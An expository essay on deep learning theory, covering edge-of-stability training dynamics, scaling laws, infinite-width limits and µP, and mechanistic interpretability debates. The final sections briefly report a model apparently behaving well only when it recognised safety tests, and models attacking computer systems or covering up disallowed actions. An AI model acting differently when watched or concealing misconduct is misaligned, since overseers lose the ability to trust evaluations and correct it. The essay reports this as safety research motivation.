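Training below the limit can be very slow. For one standard image network, Cohen and colleagues calculated the path that training would take with infinitely small steps. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along that path. Staying on it would require a learning rate below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, training took 329 steps.

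In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained why training doesn't diverge. The curvature of a network's loss varies from place to place, though the usual calculation treats it as constant. The loss can be pictured as a valley with a floor that slopes downhill and walls that get steeper along the way. If s is the curvature across the valley and x is the distance from the middle of the floor, the loss in this region might be 50 − s + sx²/2. On the floor, where x is 0, the loss falls as s rises, so gradient descent moves towards the narrow end. High on the walls, sx²/2 outweighs −s, so the loss falls as s falls and gradient descent moves back towards the wide end.

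With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the sharpness s is 20. Near the floor, each step raises s by about 0.1. Once s reaches 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so the weights bounce from wall to wall and climb a little higher each time. Each step changes s by 0.1 × (1 − x²/2), so s stops rising when x passes about 1.4 and falls by 0.35 per step when x is 3. Once s falls to 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the bouncing dies away and s starts to rise again. This oscillation would wreck training in a valley of constant width, but here it brings the sharpness back down. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training stays close to the path of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

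Their analysis covers cases where only one direction is at the limit. Usually several are, and their oscillations affect one another and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to predict each bounce and looked for the average path, which they call the central flow. When one direction is at the limit, it follows

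dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. They did not work out σ² from the individual bounces, but set it to the only value that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In the valley, that value is 2, because the average of x²/2 is then 1 and the two pushes on s cancel.

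They tested the flow on six kinds of network, which learned either to classify small photographs or to sort sequences. It generally stayed close to the real weights throughout training, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted away. It also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the jumps in a real loss curve come from bouncing between the walls. The equation also shows that a higher learning rate makes the network move faster but confines it to regions of lower sharpness.

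This result is impressive, but "prediction" means less here than in astronomy. Calculating the flow requires the network's gradients and curvature at every point along the way, which takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks and small datasets. The flow explains how large steps change the course of training, but it does not provide a faster way to find where training ends. It was also less accurate at high learning rates and for networks whose fixed function has a sharp corner, like the common function that turns negative sums into zero. Because the flow takes the loss as given, it cannot explain what the network learns or why the sharpness rises.

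Theorists have proved that progressive sharpening happens in deep linear networks. In the two-weight network with a target of 1, the sharpness is about 1 when both weights are 0.1 and 2 when both have reached 1, because each weight affects the output more when the other is larger. For networks in general, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that each model has a level at which its sharpness settles. Under this proposal, the sharpness rises only if it starts below that level and the learning rate is small enough to allow it.

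### From simple training to language models

Engineers rarely use plain gradient descent or train on all the data at every step. The central flow originally did not apply to momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, or to Adam, which uses momentum. Regis and Chewi (2026) have now derived versions for both in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*.

Small batches are harder to analyze because they make each step partly random, so the sharpness does not always settle at 2/η. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), Andreyev and Beneventano found that a related quantity, measured on the batches themselves, does settle at 2/η when there is no momentum. In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) derived equations for the average and the spread of the weights over many training runs. Their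 equations reproduce the central flow when each batch contains all the data. With smaller batches, the limit on sharpness is lower than 2/η because the curvature varies from batch to batch. The equations fail when the distribution of the weights is far from a bell curve.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge in language models with up to 787 million weights. At many points in training, they replaced the real loss with a constant-curvature approximation and simulated training at different learning rates. At most of these points, the simulation was stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at a slightly higher one, so the models were at the edge. The models were not at the edge when the learning rate was low enough, as it can be late in training, or when the batches were too small. The loss always curved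 downwards in some directions, where the constant-curvature approximation fails at every learning rate, so Cai and colleagues had to correct for this before looking for the edge.

In the one-weight network, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 makes w alternate between 1 and 5. Each step exactly reverses the one before, the loss stays the same, and training is on the boundary between stable and unstable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with up to a billion weights using a newer training rule, Muon, without momentum, and found that these three things no longer happened together. The loss could be balanced between rising and falling even though successive steps were far from reversing each other. The formula 2/η is therefore specific to plain gradient descent. Something like the edge exists in language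 models too, but researchers have to work out its form again for each training rule.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss depends on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was p, the loss is −ln p, which is about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten and 0.7 for one in two. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, with enough data and training, the average loss on new text depends on the number of weights N roughly as

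L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant. A formula like this, with a variable raised to a fixed power, is a power law. Having ten times as many weights multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so the loss falls by about 16% whether the model started with a million weights or a hundred million. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data and the amount of computing.

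Simon and colleagues call the test loss the most important measurement of any learning system. It depends on a network's settings in a regular way, though they point out that one might have expected the relationship to be hopelessly complicated. Companies now rely on this regularity. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

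However, the numbers in these laws depend on how researchers train the models and which formula they fit. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. According to this formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion weights with unlimited data lowers the loss from 2.04 to 1.85, which is 9% and not 16%. The two groups also gave different advice. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computing on larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data equally. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed a model four times its size that had used about as much computing but less data.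 Even their formula needed correcting. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted it in 2024, they found that the published constants did not match the data well.

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A network with more weights can divide the range of possible inputs into smaller regions and be more accurate in each. But halving the width of the regions takes four times as many regions in a square and eight times as many in a cube, so the loss falls more slowly with network size when d is large. Their theory gives an exponent of about 4/d, so an exponent of 0.076 would require about 53 dimensions. They estimated d from the activations of trained networks, so the theory does not yet predict the exponent from the data alone.

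Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If it needs the second most common skill a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, then the loss remaining after it has learned n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n. This is a power law, even though the model learns each skill abruptly. Other frequencies would give other exponents, but nobody has a reliable way to list the skills and count how often text requires them.

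Researchers have also suggested that the exponent depends on how networks pack many features into few units, or on the architecture and training rule. Simon and colleagues propose that the decisive test of these explanations is to predict an exponent before training anything. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues attempted this in 2026 for the exponent that relates loss to the amount of data. They based their predictions on how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens in the text weakens with distance, and how much a longer context helps in predicting the next token. Their predictions matched the results for small language models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Simon and colleagues count this as progress, but say that no theory can yet predict exponents reliably in realistic settings.

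### Why predictable loss does not mean predictable abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small language models could do barely or not at all but larger ones could do. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the model gets credit only when all five digits are right, its score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also found that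 more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

This accounts for many of the jumps, but we can't use it to predict when a model will be able to add. To predict the score from the loss, we would have to know how p depends on the loss for that task. The average loss is little help, because it covers every kind of text. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.00002.

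Multiple-choice tests have an additional problem, which Schaeffer and another group of colleagues described in 2024. A model's score depends on whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than each wrong option, but the loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. But there is evidence that some jumps do not come from the scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on certain tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when they used smoother measures.

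Trends can even reverse. One test has models judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models did worse on this test than smaller ones until GPT-4 got nearly every question right. If Michaud and colleagues are right that models learn skills one at a time, we should expect a smooth loss curve along with abrupt changes in particular abilities. A law for the average loss could then be perfectly accurate without helping to predict whether the next model will have a dangerous skill.

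### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists can derive the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming infinitely many molecules, and the law works well for a litre of air. Theorists similarly let a network's width, the number of units in each layer, go to infinity. The result depends on how they scale the network's output.

Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units, each with one incoming weight of size about 1. Given an input of 1, it adds up the units' activations, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, and divides the total by a fixed number. Training needs to change the output by 1. If the fixed number is 100, the square root of the width, the total has to change by 100, so each of the 10,000 weights only has to move by 0.01 in the right direction. If the fixed number is 10,000, the total has to change by 10,000, so each weight has to move by 1.

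When the division is by the square root of the width, the weights move less and less as the width grows, and each unit's activations hardly change. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that such a network is equivalent to an older kind of statistical model that combines a fixed set of features. Its training is therefore simple enough to solve, and theorists can predict how well it will generalise. But a lazy network never develops new features, and it often needs more training examples than real networks do. Dividing by the width itself produces the rich, or feature-learning, regime, in which the weights move substantially however wide the network is, and units come to specialise in useful properties of the input.

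Networks of ordinary size can also be lazy or rich. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell.

This theory has helped engineers choose learning rates. Trying dozens of learning rates on a model that costs millions of dollars to train is too expensive, and with the usual setup the best learning rate for a small model is too high for a large one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how the starting weights and learning rates should change with width so that every layer keeps learning features and no activation grows too large. In the example, dividing by the width makes the slope for each weight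 10,000 times smaller, so the learning rate has to be 10,000 times larger to move the weight by 1. In a full network the rules differ from layer to layer, and the complete set is called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. With µP, the best learning rate for a narrow network is close to the best for a wide one. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computing as training the larger model.

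The mathematics behind µP concerns infinite width and does not explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. In 2024, Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that with µP, networks of different widths have nearly the same sharpness during much of training, whereas in the lazy regime the sharpness changes with width. Because sharpness and learning rate are closely connected, this may be why the same learning rate works across widths.

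Theorists who reason this way usually assume that a real network is a rough approximation of an infinite one, just as a weather model's grid is a rough approximation of continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size saves money but otherwise tends to make a network worse. They say the hypothesis would be false if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit unavailable any other way. They apply the same idea to other finite settings, including the learning rate.

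The hypothesis survives one possible counterexample, the edge of stability, where large steps hold the sharpness down and infinitely small ones do not. Large learning rates sometimes improve generalisation, but the central flow has much the same effect on the sharpness without finite steps, because it adds a penalty to a smooth path. Any benefit from lower sharpness is therefore available without finite steps. A defender could probably deal with many other counterexamples in the same way, by adding the missing effect to the infinite model, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. It is also unclear which infinite network a real one is supposed to approximate. When theorists let the number of layers go to infinity, they can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. These choices lead to different limits, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear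 which is more important.

### Whether different networks learn the same things

Laws of training are more valuable if they hold for many kinds of network, and some networks of different kinds do behave alike. Diffusion models make pictures by starting from random noise and removing it little by little. Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures.

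Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, which they called "platonic". They compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the other pictures that produced the most similar activations in the vision model. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then counted how many of these nearest neighbours the two models shared. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

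Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found in 2026 that the apparent convergence of networks' representations depends on how one measures similarity. Common measures tend to give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One can estimate this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then recalculating the score. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of the activations. The networks' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. A vision model and a language model might therefore both place cats near dogs, but at different distances. Simon and colleagues accept that apparent convergence depends on the measure, and they list finding the right one among the field's open problems.

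### Objections to the programme

Some people doubt that there will be a theory of deep learning because able researchers have been looking for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that they can test ideas quickly by experiment. They add that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The results on sharpness, scaling and width support this reply, since nearly all of them are less than ten years old. These results also mostly started from measurements, or from simplified networks whose behaviour researchers could calculate and check, whereas many earlier theorists looked for guarantees.

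A second worry is that the networks theorists can solve are far too simple to tell us much about large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will take a long time, but they expect "local theories" of parts of the process to be useful in the meantime, as µP already is. This is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to expect it to lead to a single theory. The lazy regime leaves out feature learning, deep linear networks can only learn linear functions, and the central flow does not refer to layers or data. Simon and colleagues admit that no unified framework yet covers networks that are both deep and nonlinear.

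The most serious objection is that the missing piece is a theory of data. No learning method can generalise on arbitrary data, so deep learning must rely on something that photographs, sentences and protein sequences have in common. The experiments with random labels support this, because whether the same network generalised depended only on its labels. Simon and colleagues reply that we need theories of both the data and how networks learn from it, and they include both in learning mechanics. They mention some regularities that a theory of data might start from. In most languages, for instance, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Images and sentences are also both made of parts that contain smaller parts.

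Much of the objection still holds, because the 2/η limit and µP apply to almost any data and so cannot explain why a network trained on photographs learns to recognise cats. The scaling exponents probably depend on the data, but researchers usually have to measure them by training models. Cagnetta and colleagues' calculation is the sort of result that would answer the objection, because it uses the text to predict a number that researchers can test by training models, though so far it covers only one exponent, for small models.

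## Mechanisms inside trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the steps a particular trained network uses to perform its task, which laws of training do not describe. Its clearest success so far is explaining how a small trained network adds numbers.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 40 + 90 gives 17. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of ordinary units called neurons, which process the result. This transformer had one layer of each kind, with 512 neurons and fewer than a quarter of a million weights in total. Its attention layer moved information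 from the two numbers to the equals sign after them. The network scored every number from 0 to 112, and its answer was the number with the highest score.

The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so its input did not show that 41 comes after 40. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, as expected if it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking".

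The trained network's addition is like adding angles on a circle where the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 40 is at 127.4 degrees and 90 is at 286.7 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. Dropping the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113 from the ordinary sum, 130.

The network has no direct way to add angles. Its first weights turn each number into a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle. For 40 these are −0.608 and 0.794, and for 90 they are 0.288 and −0.958. The attention layer and the neurons then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

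cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The first comes to 0.586 and the second to 0.811, which are the coordinates of 17. The last weights then score each possible answer C by computing

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

This is 1 when C is 17 and less for every other number. But 18 is only 3.19 degrees away, so it scores 0.998, and a small error could make the network output 18 instead.

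Using several circles at once solves this problem. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five. Instead of being one place apart, consecutive numbers are 14 places apart on the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. On the first circle, 18 is 44.6 degrees from 17 and scores only 0.71. The number 25 scores 0.998 there, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make nearly a full turn, but on the second circle it is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

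The network could solve the sums another way, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence that it uses this method. The activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. The weights from the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines for the five circles, with less than 0.55% left over. Most neurons match a simple formula that involves only one circle. They also intervened by deleting parts of the network's activity, rather than swapping activations between inputs. Deleting the waves for the five circles left the network no better than guessing, while deleting all the other waves slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's scores with scores from the formula, the loss on new sums fell to a fifth of its previous value.

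The explanation also accounts for the late jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance across the training run, both with only the five circles and without them. The circles developed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a change from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The new method is certainly much shorter, since a handful of waves replaces a table of 12,769 sums.

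Later work used this picture to make new predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently. They predicted that a network that had generalised could go back to memorising, and found that this happened when they continued training it on a small enough set of examples. Explanations in the older sciences also make new predictions that can be tested. However, researchers usually have to understand the finished mechanism before they can look for early signs of it, so the method gives little warning of an ability that nobody has studied yet.

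### The clock and the pizza

Another network trained on almost the same task may add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the method just described, which they call the Clock. Another, whose attention they fixed so that it gave both numbers equal weight, learned a method they call the Pizza.

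Both methods place the numbers on a circle, but the Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve. The point halfway between 12 and 1 lies in the same direction, and the point halfway between 6 and 7 is on the same line, on the other side of the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line nearest to the halfway point. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

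This fails for numbers opposite each other. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles again solves the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when they left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

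Unlike the Clock method, the Pizza method should make a network less confident about sums whose inputs are far apart, because the halfway point between them is closer to the centre. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the second network but not in the first. When they isolated one circle of the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who had not thought of the Pizza method might have accepted the Clock formula's fit as good enough.

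When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza methods. Some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side, and some did not arrange the numbers in a circle at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. That is plausible for the Clock and the Pizza, since both place numbers on several circles and choose the answer that does best on all of them together. They can be described as two methods or as two versions of one, depending on how much detail the description includes.

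### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Modular addition has a known mathematical structure, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise the sines and cosines in their network. For larger networks, whose tasks have no known formula, researchers hoped to learn what each neuron responds to and then trace the connections between neurons. When they tried this on InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron "polysemantic" if it seems to respond to several unrelated things, and they soon found many more in language models.

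The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. A layer with four neurons can represent four features if each has its own neuron, but six if each activates a different pair. "Cat" might activate neurons 1 and 2, "car" neurons 1 and 3, and "boat" neurons 1 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to three unrelated things, but the layer as a whole can still tell them apart. The layer can confuse features only when several occur together. For example, a cat together with the feature stored in neurons 3 and 4 activates all four neurons, and so does a car together with the feature stored in neurons 2 and 4. This seldom happens when most features are rare, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the occasional confusion.

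If networks work this way, examining neurons one at a time is hopeless. The attempted remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It receives a layer's activations, passes them through a hidden layer that is usually much larger, and has to reproduce them at its output. Its loss is typically

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the hidden activations),

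where λ is a number the researchers choose. The second term makes it costly to use many hidden units, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of activations with just a few. For the four neurons, it could have six hidden units, one for each pair. Given activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, it would switch on only the unit for "cat". Researchers would then study these six units in place of the original four.

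Autoencoders reproduce a network's activations only approximately, and Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the errors matter more than they seem to. When researchers replace the real activations in one layer with an autoencoder's output, the language model usually predicts text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers, which could reduce performance further. Autoencoders can also find sensible-looking features in networks with random weights, so a convincing list of features is not enough to show that a model uses them.

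### Whether networks were tangled in the first place

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

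In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could retrieve it. In the layer with four neurons, retrieval would require a later neuron that responds when neurons 1 and 3 are active together. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

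Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable. He added architectural improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. He found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks that run short of neurons use the same neuron for unrelated things, so the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. This is the best evidence in the essay because it tests a falsifiable prediction of the superposition hypothesis. However, it comes from one family of image networks, and Cammarata himself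 judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

His estimate for language models is rougher. Their neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Two studies from 2023 had much less encouraging results. In a small model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

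Better tools and newer models may explain part of this improvement, but Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on how one counts, including how weak an activation can be before it is ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looks only at strong activations in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

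Researchers must also choose what to count as one job. Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's original job expands into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not watched this happen would probably have called the neuron polysemantic. The history makes the connection believable, but people can find a link between almost any two things if they try hard enough. A useful control would be to mix the triggers of two randomly chosen neurons and see how often the same reviewers thought they had found a single job.

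Predicting a neuron's activity is a stricter test than finding a theme in it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A second AI model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time. However, it only had to tell those passages from random text, and a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Wyoming. In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They accept that some neurons really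 are polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations on the grounds that weak ones contribute little. They studied a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by 2.9%. They call this increase modest, but the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models predicts about the same increase from halving both the weights and the training data of their model Chinchilla. By that comparison, the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, contribute a good deal.

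### What others have found since

The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal experiment on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In every family of models without separate experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Tigges and colleagues had left alone one group of neurons that is always on in the model they tested. When inneratom-ai included this group, the share of neurons kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. The bloggers have not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

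*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which reports research done at Anthropic, further supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, and the program is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the paper found that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

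In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons therefore seem more useful than most researchers had believed.

Several researchers are unconvinced that Cammarata's essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to explain networks, thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, finds the essay interesting but does not think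 it significantly changes the overall outlook.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a network works. In the network that adds, most neurons had a simple description, a wave at one frequency. Nanda and colleagues had to study how the waves combine to learn that the network adds angles, because a complete list of the waves would not have revealed it. Zhong and colleagues showed that networks with the same kind of circles can combine them differently. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and says some people have taken his claims too far.

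testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a separate problem, which is that the results depend on the texts that researchers use. People want to understand models largely so that they can foresee what the models will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should help predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

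Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. This commercial interest is a reason to want more outside tests, but not to dismiss results that anyone can check on an open model.

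### Two laboratories change course

By the time Cammarata published, some of the best-known supporters of explaining a large network completely had already abandoned the idea. Nanda had joined Google DeepMind. In December 2025, its interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

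The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They made the reconstructions more accurate, but did not know what a given error meant or how small it needed to be. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on a task. For example, they expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar text than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows about a particular person. The team decided that this was not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

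They also list obstacles that affect more than one method. When researchers switch off part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment is misleading about what the disabled part did. Models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and exchange many messages with users, so an explanation of how a model produces one token covers very little of what it does.

An example from Anthropic persuaded the team that partial understanding can be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no bad behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition while the model was running, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from comparing two prompts, and much more elaborate autoencoders did not produce a better one.

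Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and the company needs to find out why. Methods that translate a model's activations into ordinary text have proved more practical for this work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*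 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. The team does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be the main defence.

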